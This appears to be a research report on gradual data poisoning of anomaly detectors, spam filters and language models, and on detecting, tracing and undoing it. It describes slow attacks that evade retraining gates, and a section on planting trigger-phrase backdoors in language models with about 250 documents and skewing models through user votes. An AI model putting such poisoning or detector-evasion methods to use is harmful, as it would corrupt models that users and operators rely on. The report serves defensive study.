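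*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier report on the same project, gave a slightly lower figure of 24% for the attacker who could see one link. It also reported that letting the detector use more than four directions did not protect it.

### The slow version

In the "boiling frog" attack, the junk traffic starts small and grows over several weeks. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's data. Before each retraining, it filtered that data by discarding any five-minute interval it had flagged as anomalous.

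Nelson tested four poisoning speeds, measured by the weekly growth in average traffic on the attacked links. At 15% a week, the share of floods missed rose from 3.67% to more than 70% in three weeks. At 5%, it reached 50% in the same time, and at 2% it passed 50% within ten weeks. At 1%, it also rose greatly, but over a longer period.

The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach a 50% miss rate in a single week. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* presents the slow attack as a trade-off in which the attacker injects much less traffic but needs somewhat more time. However, the total increase is not much smaller, since growth of 5% a week, compounded over three weeks, leaves traffic about 16% above its original level. The attacker's main advantage is that no week differs from the previous one by more than 5%. As in the PSI example, a fixed reference window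 would remove much of that advantage.

The gate did little to stop the slow attacks. At the three lower speeds, it rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15% a week, it rejected a relatively high share at first. After about a month, the detector had learned to accept the junk traffic, and the rejection rate had fallen to the level of the slower attacks even though the junk traffic was still growing.

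An operator monitoring the number of rejected training examples would have seen a burst of rejections followed by a return to normal, and might well have concluded that the problem was over. A falling rejection rate is reassuring only if the gate does not depend on the model being skewed.

All the multi-week results come from simulated traffic. The six months of real data changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Nelson therefore fitted daily and weekly cycles to the real flows, added random noise and occasional harmless spikes, and generated weeks whose underlying pattern never changed. Nelson argues that this favours the detector, because the traffic contains no legitimate drift that could be mistaken for an attack. That seems right for the ordinary detector, but stable traffic may have made the countermeasure look better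 than it would in practice.

### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, proposed a detector that is harder to poison. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with a large standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

where the values rᵢ are the positions of the measurements along a direction. The two measures react very differently to an extreme value:

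| Measurements | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 40 | 13.7 | 1 |

An attacker who controls less than half the data can shift the median absolute deviation (MAD) only to a limited extent, but one who controls half can shift it without limit. ANTIDOTE similarly sets its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the distances seen in training. Otherwise, junk traffic could raise the threshold without changing the directions.

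With one week of poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector at any given level of junk traffic. Its AUC was very slightly lower on clean data, but already higher when poisoning added 5% to the traffic. ANTIDOTE did better on most of the 144 flows, and where it did slightly worse, both detectors were still very accurate.

It also did much better against slow poisoning:

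| Weekly growth in traffic | Ordinary detector | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Misses over 50% of floods after ten weeks | Misses under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | Misses 50% after three weeks | Miss rate peaks after a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Misses over 70% after three weeks | Miss rate peaks after a few weeks, then falls |

The faster attacks failed because, as the junk traffic grew, ANTIDOTE flagged a larger share of it as abnormal and discarded it before the next retraining. At the two slowest speeds, 1% and 2%, ANTIDOTE rejected only about 9% of the junk traffic, and its miss rate rose gradually before it seemed to level off. Robust statistics therefore prevented much of the damage, but attackers still gained an advantage by going slowly.

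Results in a live network are likely to be weaker for two reasons. First, only junk traffic kept growing in the simulation, whereas in a real network a popular new service would also grow from week to week, and ANTIDOTE might discard its traffic until someone intervened. Second, the attacks were designed for ordinary PCA. The attacker who could see the whole network was the most effective against the ordinary detector and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, probably because the poison was so closely fitted to ordinary PCA. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be, although robust estimators make a complete collapse unlikely.

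### How honest data limit the shift

ANTIDOTE's miss rate seemed to level off under the slowest attacks, as the toy spam filter's boundary did after five cycles. A simple detector illustrates when honest data can keep a model from shifting.

Suppose a detector accepts any measurement within a distance R of a centre. In every retraining cycle, the new centre is the average of the latest accepted data. Honest measurements all lie close to zero, where the centre starts. The attacker supplies a share v of the data and places it at the edge of the accepted region, always on the same side. If the centre is now at c, the next one is

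c′ = v(c + R)

The first cycle moves the centre to vR, the second to vR + v²R, and so on. If v is below one half, the centre never gets further than

vR / (1 − v)

| Attacker's share of the data | Centre after 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 R | 0.11 R | 0.11 R |
| 30% | 0.30 R | 0.42 R | 0.43 R |
| 50% | 0.50 R | 0.88 R | 1.00 R |
| 60% | 0.60 R | 1.18 R | 8.18 R |

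At 10%, the attacker gains almost nothing by continuing after the second cycle. At 60%, however, the centre has moved more than R by the third cycle, so the detector rejects the honest measurements as anomalies. From then on it trains only on the attacker's data, and the centre moves by a full R every cycle.

An operator can prevent this runaway by stopping retraining when the detector starts to reject too much honest data, but needs some verified normal cases to measure that. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) studies such detectors and tests its results on real web traffic. It finds that poisoning is effective when the attacker is unconstrained, but that limits on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false positive rate can strictly cap the attacker's gains.

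This is consistent with the covert-attack results discussed earlier, in which small shifts could do growing amounts of harm before anyone noticed. Limiting the size of a shift does not limit how long it lasts, so a centre held at 0.11 R may still let through some attacks every day for years.

The effect of poisoning depends on the attacker's share of the part of the data under attack. In the Abilene experiments, the junk traffic was a small part of all traffic but a substantial part of one flow. Similarly, a user with 0.1% of all votes on a website may have cast every vote on an obscure page, leaving no honest votes there to correct the model.

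### Detectors in industrial plants

Sensors are an extreme case, because an attacker who takes over a sensor controls all its readings. Industrial control systems use such readings to run pumps, valves and engines, and many researchers have proposed neural networks to detect attacks on these systems. A typical example is an autoencoder, which compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original readings. An autoencoder trained on normal operation should reconstruct normal readings well and unusual ones badly.

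At each moment, the detectors in these studies take the largest reconstruction error across all the sensors. They raise an alarm only if that error stays above a threshold for a whole window. With a threshold of 0.2 and a window of three readings, errors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 would raise no alarm, because the last is below the threshold. This rule avoids false alarms from brief spikes, but it also lets an attacker exceed the threshold briefly without being detected.

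The drift that makes operators retrain these detectors can be severe. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites earlier work that compared two datasets collected from the same test plant at different times. The plant's behaviour had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data could become useless.

The first poisoning results suggested that autoencoders were hard to skew. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The data covered 51 sensors and actuators, read every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. They chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. Seven of these involved water levels. For example, an attacker could report a low level in a full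 tank so that the plant would keep filling it until it overflowed.

The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule, and could introduce false readings gradually. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks. It worked on artificial wave-shaped signals, but only for a limited range of attack types and sizes.

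The later paper by Kravchik and colleagues appeared in December 2020, ten months after the first, and contradicted the earlier claim that these detectors resist poisoning. It used the same two general methods of generating poisoned data and reported that they were effective on both artificial and real industrial data. The first result is better understood as a failure of the particular attacks than as proof of a robust detector. This problem is common in security research, where a defence can look strong until someone improves the attack.

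Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to more datasets and to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Unlike recorded data, the simulation shows how a plant reacts to false readings. The controllers respond by, for example, opening a valve or changing a pump's speed, which affects other sensors and can make the poison easier to detect and the planned attack less effective. Poisoning still worked in their experiments, but the live control loop made it considerably harder, and the attacker needed two extra neural networks to predict how the plant and detector would respond.

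Keeping the retraining schedule secret and duplicating sensors would help less than one might expect. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the schedule can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait longer than that between steps. Duplicate sensors protect against faults, but an attacker who can reach one can often reach the other, since they tend to be in the same place and come from the same supplier. To get a verified reading, the operator might have to send a technician to measure the water level by hand.

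### Whether the findings conflict

The network detector failed within three weeks and the plant detector withstood all ten attacks, but the experiments differed in ways that would produce different results even if both detectors were equally easy to skew.

| | Abilene detector | First SWaT experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training data in each cycle | Previous week only | All earlier data plus the new data |
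| What the attacker controls | Extra traffic on one flow | All readings from the chosen sensors |
| What counts as success | A higher share of missed floods | No alarm during a chosen attack, and none on normal data |

The last row probably matters most. The Abilene experiments could measure partial damage, so a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 28% counted as a serious failure. In the SWaT experiments, an attack counted as detected if it still raised a single alarm, so a detector could become noticeably weaker by the Abilene standard and still pass.

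The attacker also had to avoid triggering alarms on normal data, which made the attack harder. Too much poison caused the detector to flag normal readings, and the poisoning algorithms then had to add clean data until the false alarms stopped. A rise in false alarms after retraining is therefore a possible sign of tampering, and operators have reason to check for it before raising the threshold.

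The choice of training data affects how quickly poisoning skews a model and how quickly the model recovers. The Abilene detector was trained only on the past week's traffic, so junk traffic took effect quickly, but one clean week could restore the detector if it had not begun to reject legitimate traffic. A detector that keeps all its old data is slower both to skew and to recover. When Kravchik and Shabtai retrained on a random mixture of old and new data, the attacker needed more poisoned samples, but the overall findings stayed the same.

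Physical constraints are another difference. An attacker can add junk traffic to one network link without much effect on the others, whereas the water level in a tank has to be consistent with the flow into and out of it. A false level that contradicts the flow meters is suspicious even if it changes slowly. Spam filters are closer to the network, because no law of physics connects one user's report with another's.

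The findings are therefore compatible. Gradual poisoning can skew both kinds of detector, but the effort required depends heavily on the attacker's share of the relevant data, how long the operator keeps old data, and how strongly the measurements constrain each other.

### Language models and alarms based on the share of bad data

Many data checks estimate what share of a dataset is bad. An operator might inspect a random sample and accept the dataset if less than 1% looks wrong. This threshold can be too generous, even for spam filters. In Nelson's experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, the early attack that made filters block legitimate mail left the filter unusable after adding only 101 messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1% of the total. Users would soon have complained, but a targeted attack can be less obvious.

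The problem is worse for language models because their training sets are so large. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet backdooring it took roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

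If the necessary number stays constant while the dataset grows, the necessary share shrinks towards zero. Suppose an operator checks n random documents from a dataset of N, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − e^(−250n/N)

| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned share | Chance of finding one in 10,000 checks | Checks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
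| 5 million | 0.005% | 39% | 32,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 2.5% | 640,000 |

One strange document would not trigger an alarm based on shares, since every large web dataset contains many strange documents. Such an alarm is close to useless against a small, targeted backdoor, however low the operator sets the threshold.

The result is easier to reconcile with the earlier examples if the poisoned documents, though a tiny share of the whole dataset, were almost the only ones that contained the trigger phrase, as they probably were. Adding more clean text on other subjects would then do little to weaken their effect. It is less clear how far the result applies to gradual skew. The experiments planted a backdoor during one training run, whereas a spammer who wants to move the boundary for ordinary pill advertisements has to outweigh many correctly labelled examples. In the toy filter, the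 share of mislabelled spam determined the boundary, so 250 false reports among millions would have made no difference.

User feedback can give an attacker a similar local advantage. Many operators of language models train later versions on users' upvotes and downvotes, which makes these votes the equivalent of "not spam" reports. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who, as an ordinary user, could only send prompts and vote on the answers. After training on that user's votes, the model became more likely to give the false answers the user had favoured, even to people who asked ordinary questions. The effects included false facts, invented financial news and code with security flaws.

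An alarm based on the overall share of suspicious votes would have trouble detecting such a user. If one account casts 200 of the million votes a service receives in a month, its share is 0.02%. But if only 210 of those votes concern a small company, the same account may supply 95% of the feedback on that company. Measuring each account's share of the feedback on each topic would show this immediately, although an attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

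### What hardly anyone has tested

These experiments usually test an attacker against one detector or one model. A well-run operator would have several defences, including a golden set, monitors with a fixed reference window, and a gate that does not rely on the model under attack. It might also keep an older, trusted version as an anchor model to measure the total change. There is very little evidence on how well these defences work together when an attacker keeps poisoning the data over many retraining cycles.

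The Abilene experiments illustrate how much difference this could make. Their detector had no golden set, but one would have been easy to build, because Nelson measured the damage by adding simulated floods to ordinary traffic. Suppose the operator had kept some clean traffic and, after every retraining, tested the detector with ten simulated floods on each of the 144 flows. If poisoning raised one flow's miss rate from the average of 3.67% to 50%, the overall miss rate would rise only to about 4.0%, a change too small to notice. But flagging any flow where the detector missed at least four of the ten floods would give an 83% chance of catching the poisoned flow. If every other flow had a miss rate of 3.67%, the chance of flagging any of them by mistake would be less than 5%.

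That calculation assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the golden set. A patient attacker might keep the miss rate on the target flow at 15%, or skew the detector only for a kind of flood that the set does not contain. The calculation also leaves out ordinary changes in legitimate traffic, which would gradually make the stored traffic less representative. Measuring how these effects combine would require an experiment.

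*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, comes closer to testing monitoring and poisoning together. It tests a defence that recognises attacks by the drift that poisoned data cause in three common types of anomaly detector. The defence detects attacks but makes the detectors worse at their normal work. This loss of performance could accumulate over many retraining cycles, and an operator who finds it too great may switch the defence off.

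A convincing test would run for dozens of retraining cycles on data with real drift. The attacker would know about the defences and adapt to them, and the operator would respond to alarms by investigating, discarding data or restoring an older model. The longest Abilene runs covered about 20 weeks of simulated traffic, with a fixed attack plan and no human response. It is therefore still largely unknown whether combining monitoring with verified retraining would stop a persistent attacker or only slow them down.

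## After an alarm: finding the cause and undoing the damage

A monitoring alarm can come from natural drift, an attack, a fault in the data pipeline or chance, and the right responses conflict. Real concept drift calls for retraining on the newest data, but after an attack the newest data may be what the operator has to keep out. The operator therefore needs to find the cause before acting, and to avoid making things worse while investigating.

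### The order of work

1. **Freeze retraining.** The operator should also stop deleting old data. The toy spam filter drops a month of clean mail in every cycle, and after five cycles it has none left. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying the model's weights and other evidence before taking any step to contain the problem.
2. **Check the pipeline.** The operator runs stored messages through the current pipeline and compares the resulting features with those recorded when the messages first arrived. Since the messages are the same, any difference must come from the code or its settings.
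3. **Relabel a random sample by hand.** The experts see neither the users' reports nor the model's answers.
4. **Break the change down by source, account and date.** This requires a record of which user inputs entered which training set, which the Coalition's framework calls essential.
5. **Decide whether to adapt or roll back.**

The third step is the most informative because it distinguishes real changes in the mail from false labels. In this table, "agree" means that two sets of labels match about as often as they used to.

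| Experts agree with user reports | Experts agree with the model | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A different mix of mail, or a false alarm | Resume retraining |
| Yes | No | Real concept drift | Adapt to the new data |
| No | Yes | False labels that have not yet affected the model | Clean the data, then resume |
| No | No | False labels that have skewed the model | Roll back and clean the data |

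An alarm can also have more than one cause, since an attacker may act while the mail is changing for other reasons. The operator then has to roll the model back before adapting it to the new mail with verified labels.

A freeze of a week or two usually does little damage, because most models decay over months or years. It does more damage where adversaries change their methods every few days. If the model is already doing serious harm, the operator can put an older version into service during the investigation.

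### Speed as a clue

The NSA rule mentioned earlier, that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones an attack, is a shortcut for finding the cause. The NSA reasons that attackers often want quick and significant effects. It cites no data, but the rule is plausible as a statement about how common each cause is. Every deployed model faces drift, few are deliberately attacked, and the known attempts on Gmail's filter were conspicuously large.

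The table uses invented figures to show how the rule's usefulness depends on the attackers' behaviour. It assumes that attacks cause 20 of every 1,000 alarms and that 30% of innocent changes are abrupt.

| Attackers' habits | Attacks among slow changes | Attacks among abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of attacks are abrupt | 2 of 688 (0.3%) | 18 of 312 (5.8%) |
| 90% of attacks are slow | 18 of 704 (2.6%) | 2 of 296 (0.7%) |

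In the first row, an abrupt change is about 20 times as likely as a slow one to be an attack. Even so, 94% of abrupt changes are innocent. An abrupt change would be more likely an attack than not only if attacks caused more than a quarter of all alarms. The guidance's own list of causes of drift includes an abrupt but innocent change, a data pipeline switching from miles to kilometres.

In the second row, attackers have adjusted to the rule. A slow change is still probably drift, as the guidance says, but an operator who investigated only abrupt changes would now miss 18 of the 20 attacks. Speed is a poor test because the attacker controls it, and the boiling-frog experiments showed that slow attacks can succeed.

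The evidence on how fast attackers move is also biased, because it comes from attacks that somebody noticed, and abrupt attacks are easier to notice. A sudden attack can look slow, as it did in the toy filter with its five-month training window. An operator can reasonably use the speed of a change to decide which alarm to investigate first, as long as nobody closes an investigation because the change was slow.

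### Better signs of intent

Some features of an attack are harder to disguise than its speed. An attacker usually has a limited number of accounts, wants a particular result, and has to submit false labels to get it. The operator can look for signs of each.

Suppose an alarm sounds in June because the filter has begun to deliver more of the spam in its golden set. In May, users sent 20,000 "not spam" reports. Experts label a random sample of 400 of the reported messages, mixed with other mail so that they can't tell which ones users reported. They judge 100 of the 400 to be spam, or 25%, compared with 2% in normal months. The operator then splits the sample by the age of the account.

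| Accounts that sent reports | Reports in May | Reports in the sample | Spam according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 opened before March | 15,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| 250 opened since March | 5,000 | 100 | 94 (94%) |

About 2% of the accounts sent a quarter of the reports and nearly all the false ones. Suppose also that 90 of the 94 spam messages from the newer accounts advertise the same online pharmacy, while users' reports of spam in the inbox are as accurate as ever. Nearly all the errors then help one sender. Discarding every report from the newer accounts would remove about 4,700 of an estimated 5,000 false reports, along with about 300 correct ones.

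*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists one-sided movement among the characteristics that distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift. In adversarial drift, only the malicious class changes, and always in a way that undermines the deployed model. The paper covers evasion, where attackers change their own messages, but the same reasoning applies to false reports.

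Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the combination matters:

| | Attack | New bank | Badly placed button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few accounts send most of the reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| The change benefits one sender | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts disagree with the reports | Yes | No | Yes |

When a bank joins the service, its customers may mark hundreds of its statements as "not spam". These reports are concentrated and help one sender, but experts agree that the statements aren't spam. If a redesign puts the "not spam" button where people expect "delete", experts will disagree with many reports, but the mistakes will come from all kinds of users and won't favour any one sender.

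An attacker can reduce the concentration by opening more accounts. An attacker who submits false labels will find it harder to avoid disagreeing with experts, but checking for disagreement doesn't help against correctly labelled spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail.

If no group of accounts stands out, the operator can work backwards from a mistake. Training on an example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. If a user's report pushed them in the same direction as training on a later mistake would, the report may have contributed to that mistake. One tracing method adds up these similarities over saved stages of training. *UTrace* (2024) extends tracing from single examples to whole users. It identifies two obstacles: poison can be a very small share of the data, and the users' data may be gone when the investigation starts. Saving the gradients during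 training helps with the second.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. The server saves some intermediate models and updates, and uses them to look for the participants responsible for a mistake discovered later. The paper also found that two earlier tracing methods for centrally stored data did less well when the data were unbalanced, which is a concern for skew aimed at a small category of mail.

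### Detectors designed for adversaries

Ordinary drift detectors react to any large enough change, so an attacker can trick a system into adapting to false data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) presents a detector meant to ignore poisoned data while still following real drift.

The detector is built around a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the features and labels of typical cases. Its reconstructions get worse when the data change. The detector processes cases in batches of 25 to 100, averages the reconstruction error in each batch and fits a trend to these averages. It signals drift when the previous trend no longer helps to predict the next one. Two additions protect the network from poisoned data. One limits how much extreme cases can influence its training,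 and the other models noise separately and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams with 1 million to 9.6 million cases each. They either gave 5% to 25% of cases a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 false "concepts", each a consistent group of 250 artificial cases. Their detector did better than five standard ones on every stream under both attacks. Its average robustness score was 0.82 with wrong labels and 0.75 with false concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best of the others. The paper's formula defines this score as a loss, but its tables treat higher values as better, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. Without the two protections, the network was only slightly better than the standard detectors.

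The design assumes that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while poison remains a small share and may come in bursts. Even 100 false concepts add up to only 25,000 cases, or about 2.5% of the shortest stream. None of the tests increased the poison slowly. A spammer who sends slightly more false reports every month would meet the detector's criterion for real drift, so the detector would probably adapt to the attack.

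Sethi and Kantardzic instead use a second model that attackers cannot observe. They rank the features by how well each predicts the correct class and assign them alternately to a visible model and a hidden one. Both models classify the same cases, but users see only the visible model's answers. In a spam filter, for example, the visible model might use a message's words and the hidden one the sender's behaviour. A spammer who tries many versions of an advertisement can learn which words get through, but learns nothing about the hidden features.

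A successful attack therefore tends to fool the visible model more than the hidden one, so the two disagree more often. The operator suspects an attack when the disagreement rate moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level. Experts label a batch of new cases only after that happens, and the operator retrains if accuracy has actually fallen.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets, including one of phishing websites and one of mouse movements by humans and bots. Each stream had 20,000 cases, and the main attack began halfway through.

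| Response to the attack | Average accuracy over the stream | Cases that experts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% to 74% | 0% |
| Track accuracy with every case labelled | 94% to 98% | 100% |
| Hidden model | 91% to 97% | 2.5% |

An earlier detector that checked for cases near the decision boundary missed all four attacks because the simulated attacker discarded any message that might fall there.

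The results in the table come from a version that redivides the features after each attack. Redividing them can expose features that were previously hidden. Keeping the original division avoids this, but gave lower accuracy on three of the four datasets.

The method needs two separate sets of features that each predict well. The simulations drew all legitimate cases from one unchanging pool, so any change in the stream came from the attacker. In a real mail system, drift unrelated to an attack would also cause disagreement and take up some of the experts' time.

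For gradual skew, the bigger limitation is that these attacks began suddenly and did not alter the training data. If both models retrain on the same false reports, they can learn the same mistake and continue to agree. An operator could prevent this by training the hidden model only on verified data, but Sethi and Kantardzic did not test this.

### Finding the last trustworthy version

If the evidence points to an attack, the operator has to decide how far to roll back. The date of the alarm is a poor guide, because slow skew starts well before anyone detects it. Two better guides are the date of the first suspicious report in the logs and the date of the first archived model that shows damage in tests. The operator should restore a version from before the earlier of these dates. In the pharmacy example, the suspicious accounts date from March, so the February version is the natural choice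 even if tests find no damage in any version before May's.

Tests of archived versions are more sensitive when the operator compares the versions' answers case by case. Suppose the February version makes 52 errors on a golden set of 1,030 cases and the April version makes 64. The test described earlier flags a version only at 66 errors or more, so it would not flag April. But suppose the two versions disagree on only 16 cases, and April is wrong on 14 of these and right on 2. If neither version were better, a result this unfavourable to April would occur only about once in 480 comparisons.

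As with monitoring by group, the cases have to include the kind of content the attacker cared about. Experts should also check that the labels of the 14 cases are still up to date.

Rolling back to an older version of the model is safer against the attack, but it discards more of what the model has learned from honest data. An operator with poor logs may have to go back a long way, and one who has kept only the latest few versions may have no clean version to restore. AWS recommends keeping versions of both the training data and the models.

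### Why rolling back the model is not enough

If the poisoned data are still in the training set, restoring an old model helps only until the next retraining. Suppose the operator of the toy filter notices the attack after the fifth cycle, when the boundary has reached 8.3, and restores the original model, whose boundary is at 5. The table shows where the boundary moves when retraining resumes.

| Retraining after the rollback | No further action | Operator blocks new false reports | Operator also corrects the old labels |
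|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the only response is a rollback, the whole five-cycle shift returns in a single cycle, because all five months in the training window are now poisoned. Blocking the spammer's accounts stops new false reports, but the old ones take five more cycles to leave the window.

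Correcting the false labels is also better than deleting the messages, which make up 40% of the spam in the training set. Without them, the filter would learn that spam is rarer than it is. Its boundary would settle at 6.25 instead of 5, and it would deliver 39% of spam instead of 25%. If relabelling every message is too expensive, the operator can delete the suspicious ones and give more weight to the remaining spam, but this works only if the remaining spam is similar to what the operator deleted.

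The cleanest recovery is to retrain from a trusted snapshot (a saved copy of the model with its training data and settings), adding only verified data from the period since. For a spam filter, the computing cost is small and most of the expense is in labelling. If the operator returns to the February snapshot in June, they have to check the data from March, April and May. An operator whose specialists already label 400 random messages a day for monitoring has about 37,000 verified messages from those three months. The operator can train on some of these but has to reserve the rest for testing.

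Before the retrained model goes into full service, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends validating its performance, restoring the service in phases and monitoring it more closely than usual. If the attacker still has working accounts, a new attempt is likely.

### Removing poison without retraining

Retraining a very large model from scratch can be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, known as machine unlearning. For poisoned data, the results so far are mostly discouraging.

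*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image and text classifiers. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. No method matched retraining against every attack.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. When the goal was to lower overall accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean images brought it back to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved, but two other methods left accuracy no better than chance. When the goal was to make the model misclassify particular images, continued training typically failed. Overall accuracy stayed high, so an operator who checked only that would have thought the repair had worked.

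Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. The poisoned examples also moved the model in directions that clean data hardly affect, so more clean data cannot easily reverse the change.

These attacks altered the inputs and mostly left the labels unchanged. False spam reports are more like the label swaps in *MUBox* (2025), which exchanged the labels of up to 5,000 images between pairs of classes and then tried to make the model unlearn them. Success varied with the unlearning method and the attack, and one method made the model put everything in the same class. This experiment too assumed that the operator had already found all the poisoned images.

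In practice an operator usually finds only part of the manipulated data, and then even full retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and found that deleting 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not remove the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that retraining is no longer the gold standard when unknown manipulated data remain in the training set.

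Selective synaptic dampening did better with incomplete information. It weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed one type of backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A backdoor has a distinctive trigger, which may make the responsible parameters easier to find than those behind a slightly shifted decision boundary.

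*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cases where the original training data no longer exist. The method uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. It treats the corruption's effect as a direction in the model's parameter space and moves the model the opposite way. The operator must first identify the kind of corruption correctly to know what to imitate.

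More recent papers have not overturned the negative findings. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning" for language models, reports that existing methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoned data. But it relies on the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

For a spam filter or another model that takes little compute to retrain, correcting the labels and retraining is the better option. Missing some of the false labels also matters less with gradual skew than the backdoor results might suggest. If the operator of the toy filter found and corrected only 80% of the false labels, the mislabelled share of spam would fall from 40% to 8%, and retraining would bring the boundary back from 8.3 to 5.4.

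## How often to retrain, and how often to verify

An operator who has recovered from an attack still has to decide how often to retrain in normal times. Long gaps let the model go stale, but every retraining costs money and gives bad data another chance to enter. Over any period, the operator wants to keep this sum low:

total cost = staleness + retraining + expected harm from unverified data

- Staleness is the cost of the extra mistakes a model makes because it trained on old data.
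- Retraining includes computing, staff time, labelling and testing, and the risk that a new version breaks something.
- Expected harm is the chance that a retraining lets in harmful data, multiplied by the damage done before the operator undoes it.

Suppose a spam filter handles a million messages a week, each mistake costs 10 cents, and the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every week since the last retraining. Staleness then costs $100 a week after one week, $200 a week after two, and so on. If the operator retrains every τ weeks and each retraining costs K dollars, expected harm included, the average weekly cost is

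50τ + K/τ

This is lowest when τ = √(K/50).

| What one retraining costs | K | Best interval | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and staff only | $200 | 2 weeks | $200 |
| The same, plus a 3% chance of $20,000 in harm | $800 | 4 weeks | $400 |
| The same, plus $250 of verification that cuts the chance to 0.25% | $500 | 3.2 weeks | $316 |

An operator who ignored the risk of harm and retrained every two weeks would pay $500 a week on average. In this example, verification saves more than it costs and makes more frequent retraining worthwhile.

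The calculation assumes that each retraining carries the same risk, however long the operator has waited. That is often wrong for slow skew, because false reports keep arriving between retrainings. If the operator of the toy filter retrained every five months instead of every month, the boundary would stay at 5 for five months and then jump to 8.3. Waiting only postpones the harm, but it gives the operator more time to check the data and makes the change easier to see. The PSI between the two versions would be 0.54, whereas with monthly retraining the PSI between consecutive versions never reached 0.1.

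### Fixed schedules and triggers

In 3,933 simulated runs, Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only after a trigger, such as a rise in the error rate. Each policy allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and every new model went into service after a delay.

The fixed schedule spread its retrainings evenly over the run. The error-threshold policy retrained when the error rate over recent cases passed a limit, which was 27% over 200 cases on the artificial data. A third policy retrained whenever ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector described earlier, found a change in the error rate. Dasari also included a control that never retrained.

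Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and labels began to change halfway through. It changed in a single step, gradually over 1,000 cases, or back and forth every 1,000 cases. The table shows average accuracy from the start of the drift for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
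| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The fixed schedule clearly did better than the triggers under abrupt and gradual drift. The triggers did slightly better under recurring drift, because a schedule coincides with the switches only by luck, but that difference could be due to chance.

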